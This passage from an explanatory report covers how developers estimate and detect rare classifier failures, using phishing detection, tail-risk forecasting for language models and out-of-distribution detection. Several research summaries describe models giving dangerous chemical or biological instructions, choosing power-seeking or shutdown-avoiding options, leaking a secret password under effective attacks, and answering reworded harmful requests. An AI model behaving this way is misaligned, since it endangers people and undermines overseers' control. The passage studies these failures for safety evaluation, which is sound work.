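### Labelling selected inputs from live traffic

Developers can also try to fill the gaps by choosing their training data more carefully. In active learning, they select the inputs from live use whose labels should help the classifier most, have people label them, and retrain. They usually select inputs that the classifier is uncertain about or that look unlike anything in the training set.

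Suppose a service receives 10 million addresses a day and one in a million belongs to a particular rare kind. Ten such addresses arrive every day, but if staff label 1,000 random addresses a day, they will find one only about every three years. If a selection rule picks out 10,000 unusual addresses each day, including all ten of the rare kind, and staff label 1,000 of those, they will find one a day on average.

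Nobody has to name the rare kind in advance, which is a great advantage over stratified sampling, but the selection rule still has to pick it out. If a classifier gives a small bank's login page a 99.8% probability of being phishing, a rule that selects uncertain cases would pass over the page. Someone also has to label phishing pages before they disappear. The selected addresses are not a representative sample, so developers need a separate random sample to estimate precision or the missing mass.

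Chen and colleagues' system learns from live traffic in a simpler way. After investigating a page, it stores a few keywords, the steps it took and its verdict. It reuses these records when a similar page arrives, and if it finds enough close matches, it takes a majority vote of their verdicts. Recall on the social-media addresses was 91% with this memory and 64% without it.

The result shows how useful a few earlier cases can be, but it isn't evidence for active learning in the strict sense, because nobody chose pages for people to label. The stored verdicts also come from the system itself, so if it wrongly flags several small banks, the majority vote can repeat the mistake for the next one, much as errors on Google's blacklist could become training labels.

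### Giving known groups more weight

Reweighting makes errors on a rare group count for more during training. To give a group with a share α_g of the training data the influence of a share β_g, developers multiply the weight of each of its examples by β_g / α_g. For example, nine regional bank pages in a training set of 90,000 make up 0.01% of the data. To give them the influence of 1%, each page needs a weight of 100.

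The classifier still has only nine pages to learn from. If one of them has the wrong label, that mistake counts a hundred times too. Developers must also know which examples belong to the group.

In tests by Udandarao and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on 400 million ordinary image-text pairs from the web scored 46.6% on the rare concepts in Let It Wag! and 72.7% on ImageNet. A model of the same design trained on MetaCLIP, a collection of similar size balanced across concepts, scored 52.8% and 76.2%. The gain was larger on the rare concepts, and two smaller model designs showed the same pattern. The collections also differ in other ways, so balancing may not explain the whole gain.

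### Pooling information across rare categories

When a category has too few examples for a reliable estimate, developers can combine them with evidence from similar categories. Suppose a detector estimates how often pages on each hosting service are phishing. One small service has two pages in the training set, both phishing, so its own data suggest a rate of 100%. If the average for similar services is 5%, the developers can treat that average as if it were 20 further pages:

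pooled estimate = (2 + 20 × 0.05) / (2 + 20) ≈ 14%

With 200 phishing pages out of 200, the same formula gives 91%, so the average matters less as evidence about a service accumulates. Using the average keeps harmless pages on small services from being flagged because of one or two phishing pages on the same service. Developers do not need many examples of each service, but they have to decide which services are similar and how much weight to give the average. If criminals set up the small service for phishing, the 14% estimate is much too low.

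Large neural networks pool information across inputs without anyone defining the categories, because they process every input with the same parameters. The CLIP results on new combinations show how well this can work. But pooling also leads a classifier to treat a credit union's page like the phishing pages it resembles.

### Generating synthetic examples

Developers can use a generative model to produce examples of a rare kind. Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers largely on generated text, and this worked well because its researchers could describe in advance what they wanted to block. Synthetic data is especially useful for filling in missing combinations. For example, a model that can write about banks and write in Slovenian can produce a thousand imitation login pages for Slovenian banks.

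Developers who generate synthetic training data have to know what to ask for, and the generator has to be able to produce realistic examples of it. Generators often fail on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues used three image generators to draw the 25 rarest and the 25 most common concepts from their study, then checked whether the most similar real photograph showed the right concept. The success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the rare concepts. Some images meant to show an ocarina, a small wind instrument, did not show one.

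Training on generated images alone has also given weak results. A CLIP model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs scored 9.2% on Let It Wag!, while a model of the same design trained on 12 million real pairs scored 11.5%. These models are old, and better generators would probably narrow the difference. A more persistent problem is that synthetic harmless pages reflect the generator's own model of a normal page, so they may never include the strange but legitimate pages that cause false alarms.

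### What survives transfer

The sampling argument shows that a training set will omit most combinations of features on the open web, but a classifier won't necessarily fail on most of them. CLIP handled new combinations of familiar objects nearly as well as old ones, and language models recognised most phishing without training for the task. Estimates based on the assumption that a classifier can only guess on unseen kinds of input are therefore much too pessimistic for large models.

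The argument still applies to the parts that make up new combinations. A rare object limits performance on every combination that includes it, and facts from little-read pages remain harder for the best language models to recall. The argument applies most strongly when the label depends on an isolated fact. For example, a model can't infer from other domains whether a credit union or a criminal owns a particular one. It must have learned who owns the domain or be able to look it up, since a phisher can copy nearly everything else on the page.

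Even good transfer may also be too little for a deployed classifier. In the example of 90,000 training addresses, about 8.5% of future harmless addresses will be of unseen kinds. If a model labels 99% of those correctly, its errors on the other 1% alone produce a false positive rate of 0.085%. That is most of a 0.1% budget and 17 times the stricter budget of 0.005%.

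## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

A classifier that makes no mistakes on 10,000 test inputs may still make mistakes, and developers can calculate how common those could be. If the true failure rate is q, the formula for missing a rare subpopulation also gives the probability that n independent test inputs all pass:

(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−nq)

The probability of seeing no failures in n independent test cases falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. A test with no failures therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

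If a classifier doesn't fail on any of 10,000 test inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a service that receives ten million inputs a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but a service that fails 1,000 times a day would still pass this test 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once a day, developers would need to label 30 million test inputs, or three days of traffic, and find no failures.

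The rule holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier receives in use, so it doesn't apply when attackers search for failures. Labellers also have to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If developers find two failures, correct them and rerun the same test, the second result doesn't support the 3/n limit, because they have fitted the classifier to those inputs.

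### What a test misses when it misses a subpopulation

Suppose one input in 100,000 is a login page built with a particular company's software for credit unions, and the classifier gets all of these pages wrong. A random test of 10,000 inputs will contain none of them about 90% of the time. But in a million uses, they will cause ten failures on average.

The 3/n rule still holds here, since one in 100,000 is well below 0.03%. It also holds when there are many such kinds. Thirty of them would make up 0.03% of inputs, and a test would miss all thirty only 5% of the time. But the limit, like overall accuracy, applies to the average over all inputs, and for customers of these credit unions the failure rate is 100%. Good-Turing estimation can predict how often unseen kinds will appear, but not how the classifier will label them.

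A larger test can still miss rarer kinds of failure. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

### Measuring how close each input comes to failure

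A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for an input that nearly caused a failure as for one that was far from causing one. Developers can learn more by measuring how close each input came. The clearest example is language models, which usually choose words partly at random, so a prompt they refuse 999 times may produce a harmful answer on the next attempt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

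These figures depend heavily on the language model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The results still suggest that many requests have a small but real probability of failure, which a single attempt would almost never reveal.

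### Extending a line from the riskiest test inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger deployment. They start by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability of each, meaning the share of all queries that would score higher. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares:

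log(survival probability) = a × score + b

To forecast the failure probability of the riskiest of n queries, they find the score at which the line gives a survival probability of 1/n and convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose a line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives the first two rows of this table. The other rows follow from extending it.

| Share of queries with a higher risk | Probability of failure at that point |
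|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% (forecast) |

In the first two rows, the probability rises from 10^(−6) to 10^(−4), so the exponent shrinks by a third. A straight line means it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The riskiest of a million queries is therefore forecast to produce a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts, even though the test queries may not have produced any.

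Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail. The theory doesn't establish whether ten scores from a test of 1,000 queries are far enough into the tail for this to hold.

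### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to predict when Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against larger sets. In a second group of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

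They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any query about a substance | 1.7 | 2.4 |
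| Share of those queries above a chosen risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better in every row, which suggests that typical inputs are a poor guide to extreme ones. Its errors were still large, since an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in the larger set, the share within a factor of ten was 86%.

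The line produced underestimates in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because developers may release a system they would otherwise have held back.

Most of the experiments on substances measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. They predicted when the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were correct 75% of the time.

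The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas a popular service may receive billions of queries. The test and simulated deployment queries also came from the same pool, so these experiments don't show what happens when users start making new kinds of requests.

### Why the forecast is often too high and sometimes far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the usual way of placing scores on the graph tends to make forecasts too high. With 1,000 test inputs, it places the highest score as if 1 input in 1,001 would exceed it. That is the correct average share of inputs, but the line uses the logarithm of the share. On a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average about as rare as 1 in 1,780, while the tenth highest is within about 5% of its assumed rarity. The method therefore places the highest scores too close to the others, and the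 line climbs too steeply. Developers can remove this bias by placing the scores differently, but they can't remove the random error from relying on so few scores.

The forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare, risky group. The ten highest scores then come only from the common groups, however well the line fits them. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would miss them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would include at least one about 94% of the time. Even when no group is missing, the forecast can be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

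Forecasts for prompts from real conversations had similar errors. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of 2,300 prompts, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

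They also examined four measures of risk on WildChat, and the contributions of the sources of error varied from measure to measure. A safety margin that works for offensive words may therefore be too small, or needlessly large, for another kind of failure.

### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting formula will not help if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

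A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the researchers used only the adjustments to individual scores that would lower the risk.

They tested the method on the password task and on a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps, so a test of 96 grids usually included no such grid. The table shows the factor by which squared forecast error fell on new passwords and grids.

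| Method | Password task | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | less than 6 | 6 |
| Training only to reduce risk or improve performance | less than 6 | 15 |
| Training for predictable failures | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failures, then correcting the forecast | about 75 | 52 |

On the password task, training for predictable failures lowered the highest risk about as much as direct safety training did. In the grid game, it improved forecasts no more than ordinary training did until the researchers also applied the correction. Ordinary training with the same correction reduced the squared error by a factor of 26.

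The results on real conversations were more modest. The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The training sets contained the rare groups that the small tests missed, so the method can make a model more predictable on kinds of failure that developers have already collected, at least in a large training set. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new examples of the kinds they had trained on, so their experiments don't show that the method would help with kinds nobody had collected.

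### Making failures common on purpose

In importance sampling, developers test on inputs that are more likely to cause failures. To correct for this selection, they weight each failure by the input's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one kind of credit union page makes up one in 100,000 normal inputs, and developers increase its share of a 1,000-page test to one in ten. These pages are then 10,000 times as common in the test as in normal inputs, so each failure on them counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If the classifier gets 20 of the 100 pages wrong, they add 20 / (1,000 × 10,000), or two in a million, to the estimated failure rate. A random test would need 500,000 inputs on average to find one such failure.

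The correction works only if the test could have included every kind of input that can fail. A kind with no chance of selection adds nothing to the estimate, even if the classifier always gets it wrong. If its chance is much too small, most tests will give an estimate that is too low, and a few will give an enormous one. Importance sampling is therefore best for measuring a kind of failure that developers already know how to produce.

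Angell and colleagues applied this method to a language model's answers instead of its inputs. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing the numbers the model computes internally. They then collected answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. They also mixed in some of the original model's behaviour, so every answer the original could give remained possible.

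With 500 answers, the method could estimate the probability of a harmful answer even when it was about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful one 95% of the time. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers from the original model, but that comparison can't confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

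An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to requests that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but for its riskiest rewording the estimate was 28%.

They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. This made the test much easier than predicting the risk of a new kind of request.

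### Estimating a failure without finding one

Sometimes developers can describe how inputs arise but can't find any that cause a failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies this problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, two of its researchers, Wu and Hilton (2024), tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment next, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

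"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, while the other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One extrapolation method splits the internal numbers for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A sample of 1,000 inputs then gives a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the original inputs did. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but both approaches did better than random sampling.

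Combining the parts in this way is valid only if they vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that they often don't, and that the resulting estimates for rare outputs tend to be too high. Importance sampling instead gave estimates that were too low. For the rarest outputs, its search often found no suitable input, so the estimate was zero.

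Parulekar and Liu proposed reaching the rare output in stages. Their method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing it, creates variations of them, and measures the share that come closer still. Seven stages that each keep one state in ten would reach an event with a probability of one in ten million. The method does not assume independence, but it relies on a fitted description of which internal states are normal, and an error in that description carries over into the estimate.

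The best method depended on whether overestimates or underestimates were worse. When they were about equally bad, the staged method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were much worse, the method that combined parts could do better, because its estimates were usually too high. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer such a method, but one deciding which of many small faults to fix first might not.

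ARC hopes to eventually calculate failure rates from a network's structure. Its post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of failure is 10^(−18). It would take about 10^18 samples to see one failure, but developers could estimate its probability with about three million samples by measuring the three conditions separately.

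The answer depends on the conditions being independent. If the third always holds when the first two do, the true probability is 10^(−12), a million times higher. If all three always occur together, it is 10^(−6). Ordinary samples would rarely reveal the difference, because almost none of them meet even one condition.

ARC's approach also differs from sampling in how it treats unchecked inputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 on each of 100 randomly chosen inputs. Sampling would estimate that the program outputs 1 on almost all inputs, since random inputs are usually representative. The kind of method ARC wants would draw that conclusion only from an explanation of the program that implied it. If the available explanation suggested an average output of zero, the method would treat the 100 checked inputs as exceptions and still predict an average of zero for the rest. The estimate can therefore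 be badly wrong if the explanation leaves out an important part of how the program works.

In 2024, ARC wrote in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. In 2025, it reported progress on matching random sampling for networks with random weights and for trained networks with two layers, which are much simpler than current language models.

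## Can a deployed system notice unfamiliar inputs and handle them safely?

An estimate of how often a classifier will fail does not identify the inputs it will fail on. If a deployed system could recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrived, it could ask a person about them or treat them more cautiously, and gaps in the training set would matter less. Researchers call the task of recognising these inputs out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores each input on how unfamiliar it seems, and the system flags inputs that score above a threshold.

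### Low confidence

The simplest detectors use numbers the classifier already produces. A neural network computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax formula turns the logits z_1, z_2, … into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The detector flags an input if its largest probability is low. Another score, called energy, is based on log Σ e^(z_j), where the z_j are the logits. It depends on how large the logits are, while the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Logits of 10 and 4 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −3, about 99.8% and 0.2%. The log Σ e^(z_j) expression is about 10 for the first pair and about 3 for the second, so a detector that uses it can flag the second input and accept the first.

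*CORE* (2026) points out that both scores miss unfamiliar inputs that produce confident logits. The small bank's login page that a simple classifier rated 99.8% likely to be phishing is one such input.

A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar inputs. A large file-sharing service may host both harmless and phishing pages, so a classifier trained on thousands of them may still have low confidence on the next one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that confidence scores measure a model's uncertainty rather than whether the input came from the training distribution.

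### Distance from the training examples

A detector can also compare an input with the training examples. It usually does this with the network's internal representation, the list of numbers z from which the last layer computes the logits. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training example. The Mahalanobis score instead measures the distance to the nearest class average and adjusts for how much each feature normally varies:

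d² = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average representation of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 0.5. An input that differs from the average by two units on only the first feature is at a distance of 1, which is ordinary. If the same difference is on only the second feature, the distance is 4, which is very unusual.

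These scores fail when the representation leaves out whatever makes an input unfamiliar. A network trained to recognise phishing may respond mainly to password forms and security wording, so it can place a credit union's page among the phishing pages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that usually only a few features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and developers can't identify those features without examples of the unfamiliar inputs. In the benchmarks reported in *CORE*, distance-based scores varied more between two common network designs than any other type of score, so a detector may get worse when developers replace the classifier.

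### Estimated density

In the third approach, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes, developers train a model separate from the classifier to estimate p(x), the probability density of each input x under the training distribution. They use −log p(x) as the score, so low-density inputs get high scores.

However, the most probable single input can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because so many different sequences have about 90 heads. A density detector would still rate all heads as the most familiar sequence. Similarly, it might accept a strange page made up entirely of very common words.

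A density detector can also flag rare kinds of page that the classifier handles well. A kind of page that accounts for one address in a million has a low density even if the developers deliberately collected hundreds of examples of it.

Developers can also train the classifier on a collection of outliers, teaching it to give every class a similar probability when it receives one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes this as a way to reduce overconfidence. However, developers must choose the outliers in advance, and the training may not help with outliers that are very different from those.

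### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

Most of these detectors train only on familiar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when any algorithm could succeed under that restriction. They assumed that familiar inputs come from one distribution and unfamiliar inputs from another. They called detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

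"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can approach the best possible detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. One obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. Suppose a certain kind of page makes up 1% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs will include 9,990 familiar pages of this kind and 500 unfamiliar ones, so the detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting them. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, there will be 5,000 familiar pages of this kind and 250,000 unfamiliar ones, so it makes fewer mistakes by flagging them. Neither the 50% nor the share of unfamiliar inputs can be estimated from the training data, so the detector can't learn whether to accept or flag these pages.

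Detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, even for an algorithm that may collect as many examples as each distribution requires. The unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the familiar ones, and any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them. Phishers create a similar situation when they copy a bank's page almost exactly.

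Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it wrongly flags familiar inputs that have no training example within τ. The rate of these false alarms is a form of missing mass, with neighbourhoods of radius τ in place of subpopulations.

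Garov and Chaudhuri also show that one sample size can work for all such distributions if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size. Such a region can be divided into a finite number N of cells, each small enough that any two points in it are within τ of each other. The earlier bound on the missing mass then applies, and 37N examples are enough to keep the expected false alarm rate below 1%. With ten features, each divided into ten intervals, N is already ten billion. Real data usually occupy only a small fraction of the cells, so a detector may need far fewer examples.

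Other assumptions also make detection possible, for example that the distributions don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. They concluded that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later extended the theory to AUC, a metric that does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, but similar impossibility results still hold.

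Under this theory, a subpopulation that the training set missed by chance still counts as familiar, because the training distribution could have produced it. If a random training sample happens to contain no regional banks, a detector that flags their pages is wrong by this standard, even though the classifier may not be able to handle those pages reliably on its own.

### How detectors did on aerial photographs

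Many tests of detectors use unfamiliar images obviously different from the training images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used a more realistic change in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks to classify scenes in one collection of aerial photographs, then tested detectors on photographs of the same kinds of scene from other collections. The table shows results for one network and one of the new collections. AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate the new photographs from those in the original collection, and guessing would give 50%.

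| Score | AUC | False positive rate at a 95% true positive rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 72.4% | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| Largest logit | 72.6% | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.3% | 85.4% | 3.7 ms |

Three other scores had AUCs between 71.3% and 73.2%, with false positive rates between 83.9% and 88.0%.

Researchers define the false positive rate in this table in two ways, depending on which class they call positive. If new photographs are the positive class, a detector that uses the largest probability must flag 83% of familiar photographs to catch 95% of the new ones. If familiar photographs are the positive class, a detector set to accept 95% of them also accepts 83% of the new ones and catches only 17%. Neither result would be good enough for a busy service.

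The change harmed the networks' own classifications much less. The same network classified 98.2% of familiar photographs correctly and 84.4% of the new ones. A perfect detector that withheld the network's answer on every new photograph would have withheld more than five correct answers for each wrong one. The best network classified 93.3% of the other new collection correctly, so a perfect detector would have withheld about 14 correct answers for each wrong one.

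The networks did this well partly because Almansour and Tonguz tested only types of scene that appeared in both collections. Tamang and colleagues distinguish a familiar class in an unfamiliar form from an entirely new class. A classifier trained on cats and dogs should still recognise a dog in a raincoat, but neither label is right for a fox. A phishing classifier always has a correct label to choose, because every page is either phishing or harmless. Flagging an unfamiliar page therefore helps only if the classifier would otherwise have mislabelled it.

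### How many flags a good detector produces

Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. These detection rates are far better than any result in the table.

Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 flags, about 1.9%, are correct. This is the same base-rate effect that lowers a phishing classifier's precision.

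Most of the 950 correctly flagged inputs are also harmless. In the example of 90,000 training addresses, 540 of the 8,100 singletons were harmful, or one in 15. At that rate, about 63 of the 950 unfamiliar inputs would be harmful, or about one in every 800 flags overall.

Unfamiliar inputs may be much more common than one in 1,000. In the same example, an estimated 9% of future addresses will belong to unseen kinds. The detector would then flag about 131,000 addresses per million, interrupting 13% of all traffic. Of the flagged addresses, 65% would be unfamiliar, but only about 5,700 would be both unfamiliar and harmful. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar addresses would flag 90,000 per million, 84,000 of them harmless.

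### Noticing that the whole stream has changed

Monitoring software can also test whether the distribution of many inputs has changed. This is easier than judging each input separately, because chance variation matters less in a large group.

The detector above flags 50 of every 1,000 familiar inputs on average, and usually between 36 and 64. If 5% of inputs become unfamiliar, the average rises to 95, well above that range. An operator can therefore see that something has changed without knowing which flags are correct.

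Almansour and Tonguz also tested this approach. One statistical test reliably detected the change from groups of only 16 photographs, although scoring photographs individually worked poorly on the same data. Other tests needed larger groups, which take longer to collect. Every photograph in these groups came from the new source, so the experiment did not test whether the method can detect a few unfamiliar photographs among many familiar ones.

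Stream monitoring is much less useful for the tail. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the average number of flags per 1,000 inputs rises only from 50 to 50.9. Reliably detecting that increase takes about half a million inputs, and the flag rate on familiar inputs has to stay at exactly 5% throughout. Ordinary day-to-day changes in what people browse would easily hide the increase.

### Detecting harm without labels

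A change in the inputs may not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so developers who investigate every change will waste a lot of time. They often can't check accuracy directly because correct labels arrive late or never.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, measure disagreement between slightly different versions of a classifier. The last layer of their network produces a range of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set. Each sample from this range gives an alternative classifier, and the average gives the main classifier's answer.

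A team calibrates the monitor by repeatedly drawing a random set of familiar inputs and recording the largest share on which any alternative classifier disagrees with the main one. The team later does the same with a set of new, unlabelled inputs, and the monitor raises an alarm if the result is unusually high for familiar inputs. For example, if disagreement exceeds 10% in only one familiar set in 20, the threshold can be set at 10%, and a new set with 18% disagreement triggers an alarm. When nothing has changed, this threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of checks, so a team that checks every hour should expect slightly more than one false alarm a day.

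Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on images and medical records, including a hospital dataset for predicting which patients would die within 14 days. They report that it raised few false alarms over harmless changes and detected harmful ones at rates competitive with other methods. They also prove guarantees for both kinds of change, under assumptions about how the data change.

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the alternatives share. They use the same internal representation and differ only in the last layer, so if that representation makes a credit union's page look like phishing, they may all give the same wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives tend to be too similar, and they add randomness to make them differ more. MIT's lecture notes explain that when the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, nobody can measure the change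 from unlabelled inputs alone.

Other methods try to estimate current accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these estimates depend on the cause of the change. Its example is a classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a software fault records active users as inactive, which does not make them more likely to leave.

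The table compares two estimation methods by the average error in their estimated F-scores. Reweighting gives more weight to earlier labelled users who resemble the current ones, and assumes that people's behaviour has changed. The matching method pairs current users with earlier ones and keeps the earlier users' labels, and assumes that only the recorded values have changed.

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Matching |
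|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true and did worse than no correction when the assumption was false. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues propose tracking faults in the data pipeline separately, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments. But developers can include only faults that their software records.

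### What to do with a flagged input

Flagging an unfamiliar input helps only if the system can then do something better than handle it as usual. A program that reads medical scans can decline to answer and leave a scan to a radiologist. A browser, however, has to either open a page or block it. If it opens flagged pages as usual, the flag has no effect. If it blocks them, a detector that flags 5% of harmless pages produces fifty times as many false positives as a limit of 0.1% allows.

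Human review avoids some of these mistakes but takes a lot of labour. At 50,900 flags per million inputs, a service that receives ten million inputs a day would have 509,000 to review, which would take about 1,060 people working eight-hour days at one minute per input. Google's phishing system needed far less labour because its staff reviewed only a small, selected group of pages.

The system can instead restrict what people do with a flagged input. A browser might open an unfamiliar page but warn users before they send a password. Readers of an unusual news site would then see no warning, but customers of a small credit union would still get one every time they logged in.

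A slower automatic check is often more practical. The phishing detector that searches the web for information about a page needed about 4.5 seconds per address. Checking 509,000 flagged addresses a day at that speed would take about 640 hours of running time, so 27 copies would have to run around the clock. This is much cheaper than employing 1,060 people, but it helps only if the slower check is right about pages that the first classifier gets wrong.

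### When many inputs need help at once

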